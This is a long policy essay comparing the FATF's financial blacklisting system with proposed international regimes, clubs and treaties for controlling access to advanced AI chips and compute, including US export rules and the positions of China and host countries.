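In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse tested whether listing makes states legislate. She recorded when countries adopted a terrorist-financing offence that met the FATF standard, then used a statistical model to compare how soon listed and unlisted countries did so. Listed countries adopted the offence sooner. The effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international finance, as one would expect if governments were worried about how banks and investors would react.

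The FATF does not choose countries at random, so some of the difference between listed and unlisted countries may have other causes. A country under review also receives advice and a detailed list of what to change, which could speed up a new law even if no bank reacted. But some unlisted countries pass laws to avoid being listed. The comparison group therefore does more than it would if there were no list, so Morse's method could understate the effect of the whole system.

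She measures whether a country passed a law, which a parliament can do in weeks under pressure. This gives little evidence of whether prosecutors use the law, and the gap between countries' grades for laws and their grades for results suggests that many do not.

### Evidence on money flows

The largest estimate of the financial damage comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF, which covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Many things affect capital flows, and with so few countries, researchers can easily pick control variables that happen to give a striking result. Kida and Paetzold therefore used a machine-learning method to choose the controls from a large set, keeping variables that predicted either capital flows or grey-listing.

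One study found that total capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was on the grey list. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0 per cent of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9 per cent, and other flows such as bank loans by 3.6 per cent. The three figures add up to more than the total because the study estimated each separately.

For a country with a GDP of $100 billion, the headline figure means $7.6 billion less foreign money a year. That is a surprisingly large drop given how little the list formally requires of banks. Some of it may have other causes, because countries are often listed when their politics or banks are in trouble for other reasons, and the method can adjust only for measured factors.

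Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found much smaller effects in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), which used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. These counts don't show the value of the payments, but SWIFT data reflect what banks do more directly than national investment statistics do.

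*Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (Kudrle, 2009) compared banking figures for offshore centres before and after they were added to or removed from international blacklists, including the FATF's list of 2000, and found no consistent damage. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) also found no general fall in international bank flows after FATF blacklisting. A listing may even attract some customers by identifying a jurisdiction that offers the secrecy they want.

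These results can be consistent with Morse's. A finance minister has to act before anyone knows what a listing will cost, and fear of a small chance of losing 7.6 per cent of GDP can lead a government to pass laws even if the typical loss is slight. The evidence that listing produces laws is stronger than the evidence that it causes large economic losses, so the IMF figure is not a reliable forecast for a government deciding how much to spend on leaving the list.

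### When banks leave whole countries

The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements, although the value of payments grew. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020), by its researchers Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar, found that banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and weak controls on illicit finance. Banks were also cutting costs and merging in those years, so the FATF's rules explain only part of the decline.

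Small countries are the most exposed to losing correspondent accounts, because studying a country's risks costs a bank about the same whether it has one account there or fifty. This can happen even to countries that are not on the FATF's grey list. Banks in Belize lost many of their correspondent accounts around 2015, when the country was not listed.

The damage reaches ordinary companies. In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas, Kirschenmann and Schultz (2023) followed exporters in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost their correspondent banks, regardless of whether the exporters had done anything wrong. The exporters sold less abroad, domestic sales made up for only part of the loss, and their revenue and employment fell.

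The FATF's statements now ask states not to disrupt aid, legitimate charity work or money that migrants send home. But a bank faces no penalty for ignoring these requests. It may be prosecuted for keeping a harmful account, and it loses only a small fee by closing a harmless one.

### Claims of political listing

The list of 2000 contained small offshore centres but none of the large financial centres whose banks also handled criminal money. Since then the FATF has listed several of its own members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, but never a G7 country. In 2016 assessors gave the United States a low grade for its efforts to stop criminals from hiding behind companies, but that was one low grade out of 11, well short of the six that would send a country to review. Critics can fairly object that this count gives a gap in the world's largest economy the same weight as one in a very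 small country.

The European Union's list is more obviously biased, because it covers only countries outside the Union. In 2025 it included Monaco but not Bulgaria, although both were on the FATF's grey list.

Pakistan is the best-known disputed case. In early 2018 the United States and the United Kingdom pressed the FATF to list Pakistan, and it did so that June. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list, which Pakistan took as confirmation of its complaint. The economist Naafey Sardar estimated that Pakistan's three listings cost it about $38 billion between 2008 and 2019, though Pakistan also had serious economic troubles unrelated to the FATF in those years.

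The usual reply is that Pakistan's failings were real. Its action plan required it to prosecute leaders of UN-listed terrorist groups, and in February 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed of terrorist financing. India and the United States blame him for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The FATF removed Pakistan from the grey list in October 2022, after it had completed all 34 action items. Rivals may have influenced when Pakistan was listed and for how long, but it could still get off the list by doing what the plan required.

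In the latest dispute over the black list, Reuters reported on 30 October 2026 that Japan was pushing for Myanmar's removal to make business there easier (*Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist*, 2026). Its sources were a senior Japanese official and a second unnamed person, who said that at least one other major Asian country wanted the same. Japan's finance ministry then denied seeking the removal and said it wanted Myanmar to strengthen its controls. One of the two sources stood by the story on 5 November, and Reuters could not reach the other, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*日本财政部否认推动将缅甸移出反洗钱黑名单*).

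Myanmar stayed on the list. If Japan did lobby, the consensus rule kept it from succeeding, but the same rule would have let Japan or another state friendly to Myanmar resist countermeasures. The FATF debates in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Myanmar's moving deadline reflects the country's progress or its supporters' influence.

### Who would react to a compute list

A list of countries with poor compute controls would work only if companies abroad had a reason to act on it. Banks react to the FATF's lists because their own supervisors can punish them for dealing with the wrong customer. Cloud customers have no such reason to stay away from listed countries, and a developer that wants to avoid questions might even prefer a data centre in one.

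Chip suppliers are better placed to apply the pressure that banks apply under the FATF system. A data centre needs them for every expansion, and they already risk prosecution under US export law if they sell carelessly. Lenders could add to the pressure, since they would worry that a borrower might be unable to buy the next generation of chips. If a lender charged two percentage points more on a $300 million loan for 10,000 chips, the listing would cost the data centre $6 million a year before any government had refused a licence.

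Lenders would react to a compute list only if they expected chip sales to depend on it. Banks can have their own reasons to avoid a country grey-listed by the FATF, but almost all the pressure behind a compute list would come from the states that control chip exports.

### The US rule's treatment of whole countries

The remote-access rule already singles out countries. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to China, and it may add other countries later. Holland & Knight note a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that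 involve only entities the United States has approved in advance.

The bureau will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It says it may restrict imports from such a country, impose new licence requirements or lower the country's export-control status, and ban exports to the people and companies involved. Import restrictions could also hurt the country's exporters of goods unrelated to chips, such as furniture or rubber gloves.

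As a way of putting pressure on countries, the rule differs from the grey list at nearly every step:

| | FATF grey list | US licence requirement for the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | About 40 members, by consensus | One US agency |
| Criteria | Evaluation grades with published limits, or a nomination | The agency's view of the risk of diversion |
| Hearing | The country comments on drafts and meets the reviewers | Public comments until January 2027, after the rule took effect |
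| Time to reform first | Usually a year | None: the rule applied from the day of publication |
| What the country should do | Carry out an agreed plan with deadlines | Improve its export controls and its cooperation with the agency, which count in each licence decision |
| Exit | A completed plan, a visit and a consensus | A change to the rule by the agency |

The US approach is much faster than the FATF's, which takes about a year and a half to move from a bad evaluation to a listing. In that time, a country could import and resell many chips. A year's warning would also encourage buyers to stockpile. Speed is a good reason to restrict shipments first and hear the country's case afterwards, provided the hearing can still change the result.

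The lack of a dated plan is harder to defend. Despite its complaints, Pakistan had a list of actions and could say that it had finished them. A Malaysian minister who wants the licence requirement lifted has no such list, and can only guess that the country's re-export permits and planned import disclosures will help.

The bureau's judgment of risk may still be sound. Singapore's laws have some of the best FATF grades in the world, but a busy trading hub can have good laws and still be a convenient place to divert goods. The compilers of a compute list should therefore consider where chips go as well as a country's statutes, and they should publish the figures they rely on so that the country can dispute them.

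The exception for American companies weakens the rule's claim to be neutral. Under the five-country requirement, a supplier needs no licence if the end user's ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but must file monthly reports. An American cloud company in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, could buy 2,000 H100s while a Malaysian competitor there waited for a licence decision. There is a valid reason for the difference, because the bureau can supervise an American parent more easily. But a Malaysian official could just as easily see a trade advantage for American companies, and other governments would be unlikely to adopt a common list that contained one.

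The exception for approved companies in the Emirates is a better model. It lets careful firms keep buying while their government is still under pressure, whereas finance has had no comparable protection for well-run banks in listed countries. A compute list could also exempt small orders, so that a university ordering 64 chips would not lose its supplier because of a smuggling ring in the capital. Without such protections, chip sellers would probably withdraw from small markets, as correspondent banks have done, because small sales do not justify much legal work.

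### How strong the pressure would be

So few companies design and manufacture advanced AI chips that a handful of governments could stop most new deliveries to a listed country. In finance, thousands of banks decide separately whether to serve a country, so one that loses a correspondent bank may find another. A country that lost access to Nvidia and AMD would have far fewer alternative suppliers.

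However, halting chip deliveries would take effect more slowly than closing a correspondent bank account, because the chips a country already has would keep working. Suppose a listed country already has 100,000 H100s. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, or about 12 such runs a year. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 77 per cent would still be working after five years.

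The pressure would therefore build slowly. If a competitor doubled its computing power every year, a country that started level with it and added none would have an eighth as much after three years. That prospect might persuade a government that wants to build an AI industry to comply, but it would not stop a prohibited run next month. Only the provider, or a state with power over it, could do that. Suppliers can make the pressure build a little faster by withholding spare parts, repairs and software updates, although old software usually keeps running.

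A listed country could also buy Chinese chips. In June 2025 the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably sell most of them in China. If that is still roughly true, Huawei could supply a few friendly governments but not all the customers the United States turned away. The threat of cutting off American chips would weaken if Huawei produced more. It would also weaken if the United States carried it out often, because every country that loses access gives Huawei a new customer.

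The countries most likely to give in are those that plan to buy many more American chips and have no easy substitute, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. China has its own chipmakers and already faces US restrictions, so it would lose little more from a listing. The same is true of Iran and North Korea in finance, because years of countermeasures have left them with few foreign banking ties.

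## Who would set and enforce a compute standard

A few governments could pressure a listed country by withholding chips, but someone would first have to write the standard and decide which countries fall short of it. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several bodies to do this. Most of the proposals draw on the FATF, but they differ in which parts they copy.

### What the proposals take from the FATF

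Egan and Heim borrow the least from the FATF. They suggest an intergovernmental organisation for compute controls that would share information about risks and help countries align their standards. It would deal with practical matters and stay separate from broader forums such as the OECD's AI Policy Observatory. They describe the FATF's lists but do not say that the new organisation should evaluate or list countries.

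They note that the United States could ultimately enforce the scheme by threatening to withhold chips, but they think it would work better with goodwill, so they want American diplomats to begin by persuading countries that host many data centres. In 2023 they cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Only a minority held specialised AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many. A compute body would therefore first have to find out whom its standard covered.

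Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), consider a body that would set standards for advanced AI and help countries meet them. They cite the FATF as a precedent for monitoring whether governments adopt good rules and, in some cases, enforce them. They consider this help important because governments may one day deny powerful AI to countries with inadequate rules.

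In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues set out a much more detailed plan. Their International AI Organization would certify states, not companies or AI projects. Each state would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that regulation met a minimum standard. This would keep international inspectors out of the leading AI companies, whose secrets a rival state might want to steal. A state that lacked inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor its firms.

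Certified states would use trade to penalize uncertified ones. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and they could stop exporting AI chips to it. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by GovAI, the research institute where several of the plan's authors worked, describes this as exclusion from valuable trade relationships.

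After a transition period, a state might also have to write these trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues argue that this would reverse the usual difficulty with international enforcement. States normally have to act together to punish an offender, and each is tempted to leave the task to the others. Under this plan the restrictions would apply by default, and states would have to act together to avoid them.

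The plan keeps the FATF's review of whole countries but relies on trade law instead of the caution of private banks. Trade law suits chips, which pass through customs and have a known buyer, but works badly for other goods. If engineers in an uncertified country used a local AI model to design a car's gearbox, a customs officer could not tell by looking at the car, and the carmaker might not know either. A compute standard could leave out the import ban and rely on chip export controls alone.

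Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. The United Kingdom hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and three years later no such organisation exists. They foresaw the difficulty and suggested that a smaller group might start first and admit others later.

Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* is mainly about how a small group can grow. In May 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a set of principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. China does not take part. Shankar notes that the FATF also came from the G7 and now includes China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. He recommends regional bodies that would adapt the standards to local risks.

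Shankar also wants national AI safety institutes to cooperate as financial intelligence units do. The comparison is loose because the safety institutes mostly test models that developers volunteer, and no law requires compute providers to report to them. The Hiroshima code would also need new rules for compute suppliers, since it addresses developers. Shankar doubts that the FATF's lists would carry over easily. He writes that the G7 could limit cloud services in risky countries but would first have to agree on AI policy and data protection.

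### Proposals that rely more on arms control

Other writers take customer checks from banking but do not use the Financial Action Task Force as the model for an international body. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt all AI training above a set amount of compute. They would combine customer checks with a worldwide chip registry, limits built into the chips and quotas on chip production. They suggest that a treaty organisation or a group of chip-producing states could monitor the supply chain, and that a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations could set common export rules.

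They cite OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, as one precedent for the quotas. A government might well accept a duty to identify large customers but reject a foreign limit on how many chips its factories may make. One of the writers belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. If supporters presented customer checks mainly as a step towards a halt, they would lose the support of governments that want the checks for other reasons.

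According to Ansari, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites, and the NPT limits who may have nuclear weapons. The proposed agency and agreement would work alongside national regulation based on compute and an American-led partnership with companies and allies to develop advanced AI.

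Scholefield and colleagues, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), recommend a conditional safety treaty under which states would verify one another's compliance. They also note that the organisation proposed by Trager and colleagues could be part of the United Nations or independent of it. For a compute body, this choice would decide whether Taiwan could join.

### Arguments for and against an informal body

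Julia Morse, who studied how blacklists affect terrorist-financing laws, compares several kinds of international body in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024). She advises choosing one according to what stops states from cooperating. If they disagree about whether a risk exists, they need a scientific panel like the one on climate change. If they agree on the risk and good practice would deal with it, a common standard may be enough. If they expect some states to ignore the standard, they also need outsiders to enforce it, as in the FATF and civil aviation.

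Compute probably belongs in the last group, because a country with lax rules could attract the customers that others turn away. Morse's aviation example is in some ways closer to compute than banking is. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards but cannot punish a state that ignores them. The United States and the European Union run audits based on those standards and may restrict flights from countries that do badly. A compute body could likewise publish its evaluations and leave chip-exporting governments to decide on export licences.

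Morse argues that bodies without a treaty have a practical advantage, because states are more willing to revise standards and accept close monitoring when the standards do not have the force of international law. She would start with a subject on which governments broadly agree, such as preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons, and leave military AI until later. But she warns that enforcement by outsiders works only if they have clear reasons to punish rule-breakers.

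In another chapter of the same volume, the legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner is more critical. No national legislature authorised the FATF or the main international groups of bank regulators, yet their standards often become national law. Unelected officials write these standards, and the public can rarely find out who sits in the working groups. Skinner thinks this secrecy helps special interests gain control. She accepts that informal bodies are more agile than formal ones, but expects more challenges to their legitimacy as their standards become stricter.

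Both arguments apply strongly to compute. The standard would need frequent revision, which favours an informal body. However, a few chip and cloud companies have much of the necessary expertise, and they could profit from rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Microsoft is itself a large cloud company and had called for customer checks before it published the volume. A compute body could publish its drafts and name the members of its working groups and the companies that advised them. This would do little harm, because standards for checking customers contain few military secrets.

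Some people object to looking for a model at all. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the achievements of the aviation and shipping organisations but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions. The Trump administration's objection is more political. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

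That position would probably rule out a UN agency with power over American cloud companies, but it might allow a group in which each government makes its own licensing decisions and the members review one another. The FATF works this way, and the United States is a founding member.

### How concentrated chip production gives a few states power

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the advanced chips sold outside China. The fast memory these chips need comes mainly from two South Korean companies and one American company. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it depends on optical parts from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese companies supply other important machines and materials.

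A government could restrict chip production at several points, and the factories have few alternative suppliers. The United States has the most power, because its export rules also cover some foreign products made with American technology. It can require a licence for a chip that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States.

The other suppliers still matter. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 under pressure from the United States, whose own controls would have had large gaps without their help. These governments also have more to lose from some restrictions. China accounted for more than a third of the Dutch equipment maker ASML's sales in 2024, so the Dutch government has good reason to ask for a say in any standard that would make ASML lose customers.

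Taiwan is essential to the supply of AI chips but is not a member of the United Nations, and China would almost certainly oppose its membership of a UN treaty body. The FATF network avoids this problem by including Taiwan in its Asia-Pacific regional body under the name "Chinese Taipei". An informal compute body could do the same, though China, if it joined, might object to that too.

This power may not last. Ansari warns that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter.

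### Four possible routes

Governments could add compute to the FATF's work, form a new group around the chip-producing states, negotiate a broad treaty, or leave enforcement to US export controls. The first three time estimates below are rough and based on how long comparable bodies took.

| Route | Who writes the standard | Who reviews compliance | Main penalty | Time to a first standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
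| Wider FATF remit | The FATF plenary, by consensus | FATF assessors, with added compute experts | Listing, mostly through banks | 2–5 years |
| Club of chip-producing states | Technology and export-control officials from the members | Experts from other member states | Harder access to chips | 1–2 years |
| Broad treaty | All negotiating states | A permanent inspectorate | Loss of treaty benefits, or referral to the UN Security Council | 10 years or more |
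| US export control | The US Commerce Department | The department, partly through information from suppliers | Refused licences, fines and prison | Already in force |

The FATF can act quickly when its members agree. It adopted its first standards on terrorist financing within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001. It took longer to act on virtual assets, amending Recommendation 15 four years and four months after the first study. The FATF also has trained assessors and a network that covers most of the world.

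The FATF would have difficulty setting a compute standard because its job is to protect the financial system. It covers casinos and gold dealers because criminals can launder money through them. By the same reasoning, it could cover a compute provider that lets criminals buy computing power with stolen money and use it to mine cryptocurrency. But checks for dirty money would not catch a company that uses its own lawful profits to train a prohibited model. To cover that company, ministers would have to change the FATF's mandate, and finance ministries would have to send people who understand data centres.

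As a smaller step, the FATF could tell banks which payments for chips or compute may point to a weapons programme. This would fit its present work on proliferation financing and need no new body. Banks would see only the payment, though, so their checks could not replace the provider's.

A club could start sooner because it would need fewer governments. The FATF issued its first Recommendations within about a year of its creation, when it had 16 members. Some of the necessary relationships already exist. In December 2025 the United States and several partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI. The declaration does not set up customer checks or peer review, but the officials who would have to design them already meet.

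The club could also reward countries with good controls by waiving individual licences for chip exports to them. In September 2024 the United States created a similar exception for certain advanced products, including quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, when companies export them to countries with equivalent controls. If Malaysia passed the club's evaluation, for example, a Malaysian data centre could buy 2,000 H100s without an individual licence from each supplier state.

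Writing the standard would take less time than enforcing it. The FATF published its first list of non-cooperative countries almost 11 years after its founding. A compute club could probably move faster because its members already control exports and wouldn't have to wait for banks to react. It would still have to train assessors and evaluate enough countries to treat them all alike.

A treaty would take much longer. The IAEA began work in 1957, but states did not have to accept its full safeguards until the NPT came into force in 1970. Morse notes that governments have spent more than 20 years negotiating a comprehensive convention on terrorism without reaching agreement. ICAO can also be slow, despite its treaty and 193 members. According to another chapter of the Microsoft volume, the European Union lost patience with ICAO's work on aircraft emissions and introduced its own scheme.

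The technology needed to verify a compute treaty could delay it further. Ansari finds that the hardware most useful for checking compliance, such as tamper-resistant counters on chips, is also the least developed. Developing the counters and installing enough of them would take an estimated five and a half to eight years. If chip production spread by then, the treaty might lose the concentrated supply that was supposed to make it enforceable.

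A treaty could do two things better than the other routes could. It could define a compute-supply offence that many states recognise, with duties to extradite or prosecute. It could also promise something in return for inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted IAEA monitoring partly because it gave them access to civilian nuclear technology. A compute treaty could offer chips to countries that open their data centres to inspectors, whereas the FATF mostly offers its members a way to avoid harm.

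A major advantage of US export control is that it is already in place. Under the remote-access rule, the United States requires foreign data centres to check their customers if they want to buy advanced chips. It doesn't need a committee to reach consensus, and courts can punish deliberate violations.

But one government can also abandon its rules quickly. The United States published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. A foreign data centre that had hired lawyers and bought software to comply would have wasted much of that money. US export control also lacks the kind of outside review that the United States undergoes through the FATF. The US government judges other countries under its own rules, and no foreign expert examines whether providers in Virginia know their customers.

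The club looks like the most practical route to an international standard because it would need agreement among relatively few governments, which already control the main penalty. US export rules could stay in force while the club developed, and members could later sign a treaty if they wanted to add a common offence. The hardest part would be deciding whom to admit and what to do with a member that became hostile to the others.

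### Russia's path from the blacklist to suspension

The FATF took Russia off its first blacklist in October 2002 and admitted it as a member in 2003. China joined in 2007, even though its evaluation that year had found important gaps in its laws. Both countries' controls still needed work when they joined, and both then had to undergo the same reviews as the founding members.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested that approach. In June 2022 the FATF barred Russia from leadership and advisory roles and from decisions on standards and peer reviews. On 24 February 2023 it suspended Russia's membership, the first time it had suspended any member. Russia still has to apply the standards and pay its contributions, and it remains an active member of the regional body for Eurasia.

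Ukraine wanted the FATF to go further and put Russia on the black list, arguing that Russia's dealings with North Korea and Iran endangered the financial system. The FATF has repeatedly declined to list Russia. According to press reports in May 2023, Russia had warned India and other partners that a listing could damage their energy and defence deals. Later reports named China and India among the members opposed to listing.

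There was also a respectable argument against listing Russia. Its 2019 evaluation had graded its controls well enough for the lightest form of follow-up. If the FATF listed Russia because of the war, other governments could say that it was using its lists to punish foreign policy rather than weak financial controls. Supporters could reply that a state that trades arms with North Korea undermines the UN sanctions the FATF is supposed to help enforce.

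In December 2025 the European Commission put Russia on the European Union's own high-risk list. As it had with aircraft emissions, the Union acted alone when a wider body could not agree.

Export-control groups have had a similar problem. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Al Ramiah and colleagues use as a model, 42 states agree on lists of arms and sensitive technology to control. The group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so it has struggled to add new controls since 2022. Several other members instead introduced matching controls outside the group, an effort that included the American licence exception of September 2024.

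A compute club should therefore settle its suspension rules before it admits anyone. For instance, the other members could vote by a large majority to suspend one that knowingly supplied chips to a state under UN sanctions. Setting standards by majority vote might also help, although states would be more reluctant to let others outvote them on security.

### Whether a compute club could include China

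China belongs to the FATF even though the United States restricts many Chinese companies, which shows that a common system can coexist with such restrictions. The FATF requires members to freeze the assets of people on UN lists but does not require them to apply US sanctions. A Chinese bank can therefore follow the FATF standards and still do business with a Chinese company that the United States has blacklisted, although it may face US penalties for doing so.

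A compute standard could separate common duties from national prohibitions in the same way. If a Chinese carmaker rented 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, the common standard could require the Malaysian provider to identify the carmaker and its owners, record the chip-hours and report the total to a Malaysian authority. Malaysian law and the conditions on the American chips would determine whether the provider had to refuse the order. China might accept such a standard, but it would not join a body that required every member to refuse Chinese companies.

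The obvious choice for the chief reward is easier access to chips, but this would be harder to arrange because the United States wants to deny them to much of Chinese industry. If China passed an evaluation and got nothing in return, it would have little reason to let foreign experts examine its providers again.

Joining would also give China a say in a standard that might otherwise suit only American companies. Members could recognise checks by Chinese cloud companies, which want to sell to customers in South-East Asia and the Middle East. The United States could license modest numbers of chips for data centres that accept inspection, extending the case-by-case sales it began to consider in January 2026. China might also want the reports, because they could show when a Chinese developer rents compute abroad to avoid Chinese regulators.

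Joining would have drawbacks for China too. Reports on Chinese customers could help the United States find new targets for its export controls. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official approval, so Chinese providers could share information only through their own government. American officials would have similar worries about Chinese assessors in US data centres.

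China's alternative is to build its own supply of chips, and it has been moving in that direction. In September 2025, according to press reports, its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. China would be unlikely to refuse American chips if it expected to depend on them for long. It has also proposed its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025.

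The present suppliers have the most to offer China now, while Chinese factories struggle to make enough advanced chips. China has a reason to wait, because its bargaining position should improve as its production grows. If the suppliers want China in the club, they should probably make their best offer early. If they think any chips they sell would only strengthen a rival, they may prefer a smaller club and accept that it will cover less of the world's compute.

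The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

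The United States published the remote-access rule less than eight weeks after that announcement, despite the talks. Both governments seem willing to discuss shared dangers while they compete over chips. They could therefore use the dialogue to reach a narrow agreement that would not require either to accept the other's list of prohibited companies. For example, each country could require its own providers to identify very large customers, and warn the other if a private group appeared to be using rented compute to develop a biological weapon.

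### Countries that host data centres or fear exclusion

Countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates want advanced chips because data centres bring investment and let local companies develop AI. A common standard would appeal to them mainly for its predictability. A published evaluation would show them what to fix and could replace dozens of separate licence decisions. In return, they would have to check customers, and sometimes refuse them, largely to protect another country's security.

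States that host computing providers but do not produce chips could reasonably ask for a vote on the standard in return for enforcing it. Their officials would inspect many of the providers and would know more about how resellers work than officials in chip-producing states. A standard-setting body that denied them a vote would repeat the FATF's practice of letting a minority of states write the rules for the rest.

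US allies also have different priorities. Egan and Heim expected Japan to care more about national security than about public safety, and the United Kingdom to worry about the burden on innovation. Australia, with its small market, wanted its rules to match those of larger countries. Egan and Heim thought EU governments might hesitate to negotiate new restrictions after the long work on the AI Act. These positions date from 2023, but they suggest that even friendly governments would need different reasons to join.

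Privacy would be a particular problem in Europe, where courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. A European provider could report its large customers to a European authority instead of to the US government. That authority could then give other members the information they needed, under agreed conditions, much as financial intelligence units do.

Countries outside the first group of members would object most strongly. The AI Diffusion Rule gave them a recent reason to worry, because it let 18 favoured partners buy chips with few limits and put quotas on most other countries. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18, and Poland, a close military ally of the United States, was left out. The European Commission protested on the day the rule was published that the Union should be able to buy advanced chips without such limits.

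A compute club could avoid some of this resentment by publishing its entry conditions. Any state, whatever its alliances, could join once it had passed the required laws and completed an evaluation. Trager and colleagues propose giving board seats to states without leading AI companies, alongside technical experts and civil-society groups. They also suggest letting poorer countries use the organisation's inspectors, which would make membership cheaper.

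Many of these countries have few advanced chips and rent compute from abroad. They would gain little from evaluating their own providers but could lose a lot if foreign providers began to treat their companies as too risky to check. The club could give them a right to complain when a provider refuses all of a country's customers, and require the provider to explain why. Without such protection, they would find a Chinese supplier that asked fewer questions more attractive than membership.
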